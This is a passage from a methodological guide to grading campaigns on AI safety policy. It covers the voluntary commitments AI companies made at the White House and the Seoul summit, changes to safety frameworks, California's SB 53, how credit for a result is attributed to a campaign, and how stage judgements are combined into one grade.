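A promise differs from a law in ways that affect the grade. No official has a duty to check whether the company keeps it, and the company can rewrite the terms whenever it likes. If the company breaks its promise, any consequences will usually come from journalists, customers, investors or the campaign that obtained it. (Consumer-protection law and SB 53 provide some exceptions.)

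In the seven-stage sequence, announcing the promise takes the place of enactment. The nearest thing to enforcement capacity is an outside group with enough money and patience to keep checking whether the promise is being kept. If the campaigners move on after the announcement, the promise may lose its only enforcer, so the grader should record whether anyone else has taken over the checking.

### Recording a promise so that it can be graded

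The grader should first save the exact wording and its date, because small differences can change whom a promise covers. In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the White House about models more powerful overall than anything the industry had released. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model. A new flagship model from a company that lagged behind its rivals could fall outside the July wording but would be covered by the September wording.

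The grader should next divide the promise into items that a stranger could score, using the same coding rules as for a law. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" should stay in the record, since they show where the company promised nothing definite. Each item also needs a deadline. If the company did not set one, the grader should choose a date before looking at the evidence and state that the company never agreed to it.

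The grader then scores the public evidence on that date, keeping a copy of each document, and asks the company to correct mistakes. After that, the grader logs every change to the promise, with the old and new wording, the date and the company's reason.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to score a set of AI promises. It covers all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, into 30 yes-or-no items based on the original wording. A company earned a point for each item that its own public documents showed it had fulfilled.

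The team collected documents published up to the end of 2024 and used an AI search tool to find ones they had missed. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 75.6% of the scores. If both awarded points at about the same rate as in the final scores, their kappa was about 0.5, which is only moderate agreement. The team blames much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

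| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average company scored 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its members may have learned from each other, but they also have the most staff to write safety documents. The researchers also suspect that the first signatories' business already fitted the commitments better.

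The averages for each commitment differ even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
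| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The highest average score, for marking audio and images, is inflated because many companies received full credit despite having no models that produced either. The eight companies that had such models averaged about 84%, which is still the highest average for any commitment. A "does not apply" option would have prevented the inflation.

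The study is inconsistent about its lowest figure, the average for protecting model weights, which is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the body. The difference comes from Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies with no points for this commitment, but the detailed table gives it all three points. The company scores above come from that table; the text gives both Palantir and Scale AI 37%. Either average would be the lowest of the eight, so the main finding holds. But one company's three points change the average by six percentage points, which is a good reason to publish scores for each item.

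Scores on individual items show what companies disclose readily. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand the technology.

The study's main limitation is that it measures only what companies disclose. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish evidence, so a zero on another commitment may mean that the company did the work but didn't disclose it. Apple scored zero for protecting model weights, but it would be surprising if the weights were unprotected. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to describe their security in detail. But Wang and her colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the security items,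 so some disclosure is possible.

The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, even though its end-to-end encryption of messages makes child sexual abuse harder to discover. Because the study had no baseline from before July 2023, it cannot show that the promises changed what any company did. OpenAI's 83% is best read as the share of items for which the company had published adequate evidence by the end of 2024.

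The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making voluntary commitments, explaining what they did to meet each one and whether they would have done it anyway. Campaigners negotiating a commitment could ask for this report as one of the terms.

### Who kept the Seoul deadline

The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to grade because one of them had a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025. They were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, IBM, Cohere, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute.

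AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which is fairly specific about the framework's contents. Companies must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled soon after the deadline, lists which signatories had published something. The share that kept the promise depends on how strict the grader is.

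| What counts as keeping the promise | Original signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework not labelled a draft | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| The same, plus xAI's draft | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| The same, plus IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI on devices | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Fulfilling every part of the promise, according to the Midas Project | At most 6 of 16 | 38% |

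Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that qualifies under any of these tests. The last row comes from The Midas Project (2025), which graded the content of the documents as well as whether they existed. It gave no company higher than a B- and gave six companies an F. The Midas Project is a watchdog that campaigns on the subject, so it is likely to grade strictly, but it applied terms the companies had signed.

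Four more companies joined after the summit. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of those 12 were among the original 16 signatories, the same number as just after the deadline if xAI's draft counts. The companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks also shows how many include the measures called for in the Seoul text. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight describe conditions for halting development. If graders only counted published documents, all 12 frameworks would get the same credit.

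*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same 12 documents in more detail, scoring them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments earned more credit than vague ones. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers accept that their standard is aspirational, since AI companies have had far less time than those industries to develop these practices. Still, a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

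These scores measure how much a company promised but give little evidence of whether it kept those promises. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, found similar weaknesses in newer frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as fuller but with "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

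### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published its framework well before the deadline, but people soon disputed whether it was keeping its other Seoul promises. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a report on safety testing. Google labelled the release experimental, although the public could use the model. When Fortune (2025) asked in April about the missing report, a spokesperson said the model had been through "pre-release testing".

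The first report came almost a month after the release, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. On 28 April Google added a mention of external testers without naming them. PauseAI then held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office, and its British members emailed their MPs. On 29 August it published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025) covered the letter, as did TIME.

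Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it told TIME that it had given the institute access only after releasing the model.

Each side can find support in the Seoul text, so it helps to grade the items separately.

| What the Seoul text asks for | What the public record shows | Entry |
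|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Google said it tested the model, but published no results at the time | Cannot tell |
| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Unnamed external testers took part, and the UK institute had access after release | Cannot tell, because the wording leaves the choice to Google |
| Report publicly on abilities and limitations | The report appeared almost a month after release | Met, though the text sets no date |
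| Explain how governments are involved in assessing risks, "if at all" | PauseAI found no answer in reports published up to June | Not met until August |

PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of the first commitment, on assessing risks, and of explicitly violating the eighth, on explaining outsiders' involvement. This accusation was more careful than PauseAI's slogan about broken promises. The charge about the eighth commitment is stronger because Google could have satisfied that commitment in March by saying that no government had tested the model, but it did not answer even when reporters asked.

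The first charge would have been much easier to judge if the Seoul text had required a report on the day the public gained access. Google would then have missed the deadline by weeks, whatever it called the release. Four leading developers had made a similar promise at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, agreeing to let government testers examine models before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not done so by late April 2024.

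PauseAI acted as the enforcer here and seems to have obtained a small result, since Google made its statement about the institute in response to the letter. Evidence that Google changed its practice would have to come from later models. For each one, the grader should check whether Google published the report on release day and whether the report named the outside testers.

### When the company changes the words

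Companies can weaken a promise without breaking it. Stelling and her colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that both had become less definite. xAI mostly replaced the "would" of its February 2025 draft with "may" in the August version, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research originally gave a doubling of the 2020–24 pace as an example, but the new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates.

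xAI's case shows why the dates matter. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version removed them. A month before the final version appeared, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. A grader who had only the August text would find no threshold for Grok 4 to cross. The draft was not yet binding policy, so this was not clearly a breach, but it belongs in the log.

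Stelling and her colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company, although signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to explain publicly how and why their approaches changed. The researchers add that weaker wording does not prove that a company's practices have weakened, because it may simplify its public documents while improving its internal work.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

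Anthropic openly withdrew a much more important promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

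Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy replaces the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The argument is serious and applies to any promise a company makes alone, but it also makes the remaining promise very hard to check. Outsiders would have to work out how far ahead Anthropic was, using tests that rivals may not have published, and decide whether the lead was "significant". Stelling and her colleagues warn more broadly that when standards depend on competitors, one company that lowers its safeguards lowers the baseline for the rest. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse part of the change.

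The earlier pledge was less absolute than its reputation suggested. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic already said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Recording the pledge only as "Anthropic promises to pause" would therefore have overstated both the original win and the later loss.

The record of a withdrawn promise should include at least what the company did while the promise was in force, when it withdrew the promise, and what reason it gave. Anthropic's promise to pause applied only if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Outsiders cannot establish whether that ever happened, so the right grade for compliance is probably "does not apply" or "cannot tell". The promise lasted about 29 months. Anthropic gets credit for explaining the withdrawal, as it had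 promised to do in Seoul, but the explanation does not substitute for the pledge.

In the Seoul commitments, Anthropic also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. It remained a signatory after rewriting its own policy. The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve, so Anthropic could argue that the new policy is a different way of meeting the same aim. A grader should list the Seoul promise separately and leave it ungraded unless Anthropic continues work on a model whose risks it admits it cannot contain.

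Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so the grader also has to find out which of Anthropic's promises SB 53 requires it to keep. The log needs regular updates, because METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy after 3.0, two of them from April 2026.

### Cage-free egg pledges

Animal welfare groups have more experience checking whether promises are kept once their deadlines pass. Over the past decade they have persuaded many food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by a stated year. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of these groups, publishes how many companies have kept their pledges. It reported that companies had kept 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2022.

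That is far better than the record on the Seoul frameworks, but the 89% rate leaves out pledges that are not yet due and companies that never made one. Many American companies chose a deadline of the end of 2025, so they are not counted in it, and a grader should look for a count that includes them. The companies that chose early deadlines may also have found the change easiest.

Postponed deadlines can distort the rate too. Suppose 50 pledges have fallen due and companies have kept 40, a rate of 80%. If five of the ten late companies postpone their deadlines to 2030 and the tracker accepts the new dates, the rate rises to 40 out of 45, or 89%, even though no more hens are out of cages. The tracker can avoid this by keeping the original deadlines and reporting postponements separately.

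The data are also largely self-reported. A company says what share of its eggs is cage-free, and campaigners generally cannot inspect its purchases. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture publishes figures on the number of cage-free hens, which allow a rough outside check. If the flock had not grown enough to match the switches companies reported, some of the figures would be wrong.

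Cage-free egg campaigners keep a public list of which companies promised what, ask each company for its progress before the deadline, and can start a new campaign against any company that fails. This routine would transfer easily to AI companies' voluntary commitments, although these have no equivalent of the count of cage-free hens and rarely have a target as simple as "all our eggs by 2025".

### The White House Accord of September 2026

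The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives graders a chance to start properly with a new set of promises. President Trump and the chiefs of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

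It is too early to grade the accord as anything more than an announced promise. Whether anyone can grade it in a year depends on what they write down now:

- The signed text, with an archived copy, and any statement in which a company explains what it thinks the text requires.
- Who chooses and pays each auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether the public will see the findings.
- Who sits on each board committee, and whether it can stop the release of a model.
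- Who oversees the accord, with what staff, and what happens to a company that does nothing. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", and the record should show whether that job includes checking the accord.
- The deadline for each item. Where the accord sets none, the grader could announce checks for 29 March and 29 September 2027.

The most urgent need is a baseline of what companies already do, because they will soon begin describing existing arrangements as steps taken under the accord. The scores that Stelling and her colleagues gave the six companies' frameworks in 2025 provide a first baseline.

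| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 0% | Unconfirmed | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

The scores for these arrangements are based on the text of each framework, so a company may have had an auditor or a committee that its framework did not mention. Several frameworks have also changed since. A grader should therefore collect a second baseline from documents that were public the day before the signing.

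Even this rough table helps separate compliance from changed practice. OpenAI already had a board committee that could review safety decisions and a board that could reverse them, so it might satisfy that part of the accord without doing anything new. It would be a much larger change for Meta or xAI to create a committee with the same powers and let an outside auditor publish its findings, but all three companies would be marked compliant.

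## Deciding how much credit the campaign deserves

If Meta does create a powerful board committee after signing the accord, every group that asked for one will probably claim credit, but Meta's investors or lawyers may have had more influence. After establishing that something changed, a grader still has to work out how much the campaign contributed.

### Attribution and contribution

Attribution means showing that a campaign caused a result. Contribution is a more modest claim. It means that the campaign was one of several causes, and that without it the result would not have happened, or would have come later or in a weaker form. For laws, contribution is usually the most anyone can show. Researchers can run a handwashing campaign in some villages and compare them with others, but they can't observe what would have happened in California if SB 53's sponsors had not campaigned for the bill.

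There is little research on measuring influence over policy. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) analysed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy and found that they dealt with efforts to change how individuals or groups behave, and that none tested a campaign to change policy. Naeve and colleagues recommend combining several methods, because each is too limited alone.

Credit is hard to assign partly because advocacy happens largely in private conversations. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017) point out in *Refining advocacy assessment* that these often leave no record and have few witnesses, and that either side may overstate or understate what the advocate achieved. An advocate might exaggerate to please a donor, or stay modest so that a senator can take the credit. The grader therefore can't mark every claim down by a fixed amount.

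A group can matter a great deal at one stage and not at all at the next, so the grader has to assess its contribution to each stage separately. For example, the governor's 2026 budget requested eight positions for the Department of Justice for SB 53. The department had already estimated in 2025 that it would need eight people, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, so the request might have been identical if the bill's sponsors had done nothing after it was signed. To claim credit for the positions, the sponsors would need more evidence, such as a legislator's confirmation that they saved the money from a cut.

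### Building the case for a contribution

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, is a way to build the case for a campaign's influence while looking for holes in it. It has six steps:

1. State the claim precisely and name the other possible causes.
2. Write down each link between the campaign's work and the result.
3. Collect the existing evidence for every link and every rival cause.
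4. Write a short account of how the result came about, and ask people who doubt it to attack the weak links.
5. Look for new evidence on those links.
6. Revise the account, and reduce the claim if the evidence does not support it.

The claim that SB 53's sponsors shaped its final text is too vague to test, because even a trivial edit would make it true. A testable version is that at least one important provision of the signed law would have been missing or weaker without the sponsors (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action). For this to be true, the sponsors must have given Senator Wiener's office ideas or wording, the office must have used them, and they must have stayed in the bill through the amendments until it reached the governor.

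The next step is to put events in order. In the podcast interview *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener says events began with dinners at which people from AI companies and start-ups told him they were worried about relying on non-binding pledges. In 2023 he published an outline of a bill and texted the link to investors and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, but few replied.

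SB 1047 followed in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic account, says that much of the bill's detail and support came from its three co-sponsors, including Encode. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and was not based on empirical evidence.

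He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Wiener describes two of its members as opponents of SB 1047 and one as more sympathetic.

In February 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of the vetoed bill, protections for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The three sponsors were already listed when the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed this version for its April hearing. The working group published its final report in June, and Wiener's office then changed the bill to "more closely align" with it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Wiener announced the new provisions on 9 July. Legislators narrowed the bill in early September, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

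### Testing the claim

Process tracing tests an account like this against individual pieces of evidence. For each piece, the grader asks how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false.

Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a check on evidence that must be present if a claim is true. Suppose the claim is that the sponsors shaped the bill's text. If they had joined only after its last amendment, they could not have done so. Finding that they joined early doesn't rule out the claim, but it is weak evidence for it, because groups can join early and still have no influence.

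In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false, such as a dated email in which a sponsor proposed unusual wording that later appeared in the law. Finding such an email would strongly support the claim, but not finding one would weaken it only slightly, because most such emails never become public.

An example shows how the two tests differ. Suppose a grader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. The grader thinks the chance of finding the sponsors on the bill early is 95% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Finding them would raise the probability of the claim to only 54%, but not finding them would cut it to 20%. For the email, suppose the chance of finding it is 30% if the claim is true and 3% if it is false. Finding it would raise the probability of the claim to 91%, while not finding it would lower it only to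 42%. These inputs are guesses, so a grader who uses them should publish them and let readers substitute their own.

| Evidence | If the sponsors shaped the text | If they did not | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were sponsors by April 2025, before the main provisions appeared | Almost certain | Likely, since a senator may want sponsors only for their lobbying | Keeps it alive |
| The Decoder reports that Encode "helped draft SB 53" | Likely | Possible, since reporters may repeat a group's description of itself | Small support |
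| The July provisions follow the working group's report | Likely | About as likely | Almost none |
| Legislators removed audits and protection for contractors | Possible | Possible | Almost none, though it shows the limits of the sponsors' power |
| A sponsor's dated draft contains unusual wording that later appears in the law | Possible | Very unlikely | Strong support, if anyone produces one |

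The claim is probably true, but the public evidence for it is weak. The whistleblower protections are the provision the sponsors most likely influenced, because the bill included them months before the working group's final report. However, Wiener had included similar protections in SB 1047 and says he kept them because they had caused little argument, so he might have kept them without any sponsors.

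The sponsors' lobbying makes their part in the July provisions harder to see. Their letter of support matches four of the working group's recommendations to parts of SB 53. In a press release on 9 July, Encode AI (2025) also said that the amendments would codify the group's recommendations. The sponsors were sensible to tell the governor that his own experts had asked for the bill. But the more closely the bill follows the experts' report, the less the sponsors can have added to it.

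The sponsors may still have done important work. The working group endorsed no bill, so somebody had to turn its general advice about transparency into legal duties, definitions and deadlines. The sponsors may have done much of this, or Wiener's staff and the legislature's lawyers may have.

Opponents' influence on the text is better documented. The Assembly privacy committee attributed the September cuts to their concerns. OpenAI may also have influenced the text. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules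 that are at least as strict as California's. A grader would need to check whether earlier drafts already contained that provision.

Private messages could settle some of this. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Calvin said the company demanded his communications with California lawmakers about SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin called this intimidation of a critic and that Encode had only three full-time employees. An evaluator should not want evidence obtained that way, but Encode could choose to share its drafts and emails.

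A campaign will share its most flattering messages, so the grader should also ask one of Wiener's staff, a sponsor and an opposing lobbyist which provisions changed and who changed them, before any of them hears the others' answers. Even then, nobody can know how many more cuts legislators would have made if the sponsors had not objected.

### The rival causes

The sponsors' influence on the text is a separate question from why the bill became law. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 helps answer the second question, because a factor equally present for both bills cannot by itself explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

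Public alarm was present both times. Wiener says polls found close to 80% support for SB 1047, including one that supporters and opponents ran together. Kevin Frazier, one of his interviewers, doubted that such polls mean much when few people understand the subject. The support the polls found did not prevent the veto. Wiener and outside sponsors were also involved both times. All three may have been necessary, but something else must have changed.

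One change was that Newsom now had recommendations he had commissioned himself from a working group. According to Transformer, they mostly mirrored the policies he had vetoed, apart from legal liability. The bill had also changed, and no longer made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The companies acted differently too. Anthropic supported SB 53, and much of the industry's lobbying moved from public articles to Wiener's office. Wiener had written to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their input, and most industry executives stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty, which runs a newsletter on technology policy.

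The working group and the milder bill therefore seem the most likely reasons Newsom signed SB 53. His stated objections to SB 1047 explain less. He had complained that it covered only the most expensive models, yet most of SB 53's duties apply only to very large frontier developers.

These causes were also not independent of the campaign. Supporters of SB 1047 got it through the legislature, Newsom vetoed it, and he convened the working group because of that veto. A grader who subtracts the working group's contribution from the campaign's credit would be subtracting something the campaign helped to create. Some of the credit for SB 53 therefore belongs to the sponsors of the failed bill. Encode sponsored both bills, but the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, sponsored only SB 1047.

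Legislators' own contributions also need to be counted separately. Buffardi and colleagues found that decision-makers are often advocates themselves, who recruit colleagues and invite outside groups to add pressure. Wiener fits this description. If he would have written a similar bill anyway, his sponsors may have contributed mainly by helping him pass it.

### Credit for laws in other states

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. Carnegie's president helped lead Newsom's working group, so the organisation has some reason to see the California law as influential.

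For New York, the order of events is only weak evidence of this, because a bill was already moving there when California's passed. Ideas also travelled in the other direction. Wiener says he worked with legislators from New York, and the sponsors compare CalCompute in their letter to a computing cluster that New York was already building.

A good test would be whether a distinctive feature of SB 53, such as its four-part definition of a critical safety incident, entered another state's bill after September 2025. New York's stricter deadline for reporting incidents cannot have come from SB 53. Even clear copying would show only that the California law had influence. To claim a direct contribution in New York or Illinois, the sponsors would need evidence that they had worked on those bills or advised the people who did.

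### What advocates do after the signing

*Beyond the Win* is one of the few studies of what campaigners can contribute after a law is enacted. Stachowiak and colleagues used their 11 interviews to describe three types of work, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Type of work | What advocates do | Evidence of a contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative advocacy | Influence the rules that an agency writes to apply the law | The agency adopts a change the group proposed |
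| Implementation advocacy | Help to put the law into practice, for example by training staff, telling people about a new service or raising money for monitoring | Officials or the public use the help |
| Ongoing capacity maintenance | Keep legislators interested so that opponents cannot easily repeal or weaken the law | A legislator whom the group has briefed defends the law or its budget |

SB 53 offers openings for the first type. The Office of Emergency Services may write regulations on equivalent federal rules, and the Department of Technology must consult outsiders before recommending which developers the law should cover. The Assembly committee's description of that consultation lists academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies but not advocacy groups, so the sponsors may have to push to take part.

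The study contrasts the $70,000 summer-meals campaign with one that won a programme to prepare four-year-olds for school. The summer-meals advocates paid little attention while officials wrote the rules. The school programme's advocates knew the subject well enough to help develop the regulations. They also found school districts that would start early as examples for the rest, set up groups in which districts could solve problems together, and brought in private funders to pay for a fuller evaluation.

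The school programme went much better, but its advocates had other advantages. The state introduced it over several years, it added nothing to the state's costs, and one of the largest districts was already trying something similar. The contrast makes it plausible that work after enactment matters, but the two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much.

Most of the interviewees preferred partnering with agencies to acting as watchdogs, but in the same paper Stachowiak and colleagues also suggest that advocates form watchdog groups to monitor how officials write and carry out rules. The Midas Project has made its complaints about OpenAI publicly.

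The two approaches are easier to reconcile when the law regulates companies. The advocates in the study mostly needed agencies to run public programmes well, so they could have lost their access by attacking those agencies publicly. A complaint against OpenAI is directed at a company, and it may help an agency that has too few staff to find breaches itself. It could still annoy officials if it implies that they have not been doing their job. A coalition can reduce this problem by having one group advise the agency while another files complaints.

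The grader should credit complaints and private advice separately but apply the same standard to both. A complaint contributes to enforcement if it leads an official to investigate, and to compliance if it leads the company to correct something. Private advice counts once it changes what the agency does, for example by producing a clearer reporting form. A large number of complaints or meetings is not enough to earn credit.

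### Sharing the credit

When several groups win together, their separate claims can add up to more than the whole result. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing if neither of two groups campaigns for it, 30% if only one does and 60% if both do. Each group can truthfully say that the chance would have been 30 points lower without it. Their claims add up to 60 points, but together they raised the chance by only 50.

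A fair way to divide the 50 points is to give each group the average of what it adds across every order in which the groups could have joined. Whichever group joins first adds 20 points and the other adds 30, so each gets 25. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

A careless grader can make the opposite mistake when either group could have won alone. If the chance of winning is 60% with one group or with both, removing either one doesn't change it, so the grader would give neither any credit. The averaging method again gives each group 25 points.

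Nobody knows these probabilities for SB 53, so splitting its credit into exact percentages would be false precision. A few rules would prevent the worst errors:

- Credit the coalition first, and divide the credit only where evidence points to a particular member.
- Use a short list of grades with fixed meanings, such as "necessary", "made it stronger or faster", "took part, with no visible effect" and "cannot tell".
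- Begin the account before the grant did. Buffardi and colleagues found that earlier work had laid the foundations for many of the changes they assessed, so a funder who arrived in 2025 should not claim what others did in 2024.
- Do not count the same contribution twice, once for the group that did the work and again for the donor who paid for it.

On present evidence, the SB 53 coalition would get a low-confidence rating of "made it stronger or faster" for the law's text. The rating for whether any one of the three sponsors was necessary should stay at "cannot tell".

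### When the campaign leaves early

Some of the advocates Stachowiak and her co-authors interviewed thought that campaigners should move on after a win, keeping just enough staff on the law to protect it and using their skills in the next legislative fight. That can be a good use of money, especially if the group knows how to pass bills but has never trained an inspector. Others talked about handing the work to a different kind of organisation. Leaving becomes a problem when nobody takes over the work.

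The grader should record the date on which the campaign stopped working on the law. The campaign keeps its credit for the stages it had already influenced. At later stages it gets credit only for what it left behind, such as a clear duty in the text, money in the budget, or a successor that has agreed to do the work and can pay for it. A statement in the final report that "partners will monitor implementation" is not enough to earn that later credit.

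Suppose two campaigns win identical reporting laws in different states and close the next day. Before closing, one persuaded the legislature to pay for three inspectors, and gave its files and a year's funding to a watchdog. The other left only the law. Three years later both states enforce their laws well, but the second does so because a newspaper embarrassed the governor into hiring inspectors.

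Both laws deserve the same mark for enforcement. The campaign that secured the inspectors should also get credit for contributing to that enforcement, while the other should get credit only for winning the law that the newspaper and the inspectors used. If enforcement had collapsed in both states, the campaign that secured the inspectors would still deserve credit for them, as long as they had started work.

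People inside government leave too. Wiener was running for Congress in February 2026, when he said it was too soon to judge whether SB 53 was effective and predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If he leaves the state senate, the sponsors will need another legislator who cares about the law's budget and will ask awkward questions about it. A sponsor that moves on before the state's first anonymised reports in 2027 should get no credit for what others do with them, unless it has arranged for somebody to read them.

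## Combining the stages into a grade

The grader now has a separate judgement for each stage and for the campaign's part in it, but a donor choosing one of five campaigns to fund will want a single grade. How the grader combines the judgements can matter more than any one of them, because some methods let strong early stages hide a failure at the end.

### The Redstone framework

In 2013, Ivan Barkhorn, Nathan Huttner and Jason Blau of the consultancy Redstone described one method in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They designed it mainly to help funders estimate how likely a campaign is to succeed. It has nine conditions, which Redstone drew from about a dozen earlier models and revised after trying them on real campaigns.

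| Condition | Stage | Can a campaign usually improve it soon? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The legislature, court or agency works well enough to act | Agenda | No |
| 2. Events have created demand for a solution | Agenda | No |
| 3. A workable solution exists | Agenda | Yes |
| 4. The campaign has a flexible plan | Adoption | Yes |
| 5. It has strong leaders | Adoption | Yes |
| 6. It has influential allies | Adoption | Yes |
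| 7. The relevant public actively supports the solution | Adoption | Yes |
| 8. Powerful decision-makers support it | Adoption | Yes |
| 9. The institution that must carry it out is willing and able | Implementation | No |

Funders can use the conditions as a checklist or score each one from 1 to 5. To get a numerical estimate, they average the scores within each stage, turn each average into a likelihood, and multiply the likelihoods of the stages the campaign has not finished.

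Suppose a new campaign has a likelihood of 0.7 for the agenda stage, 0.6 for adoption and 0.2 for implementation. Its chance of getting through all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.084. Averaging the three likelihoods gives 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the campaign is as likely to succeed as to fail.

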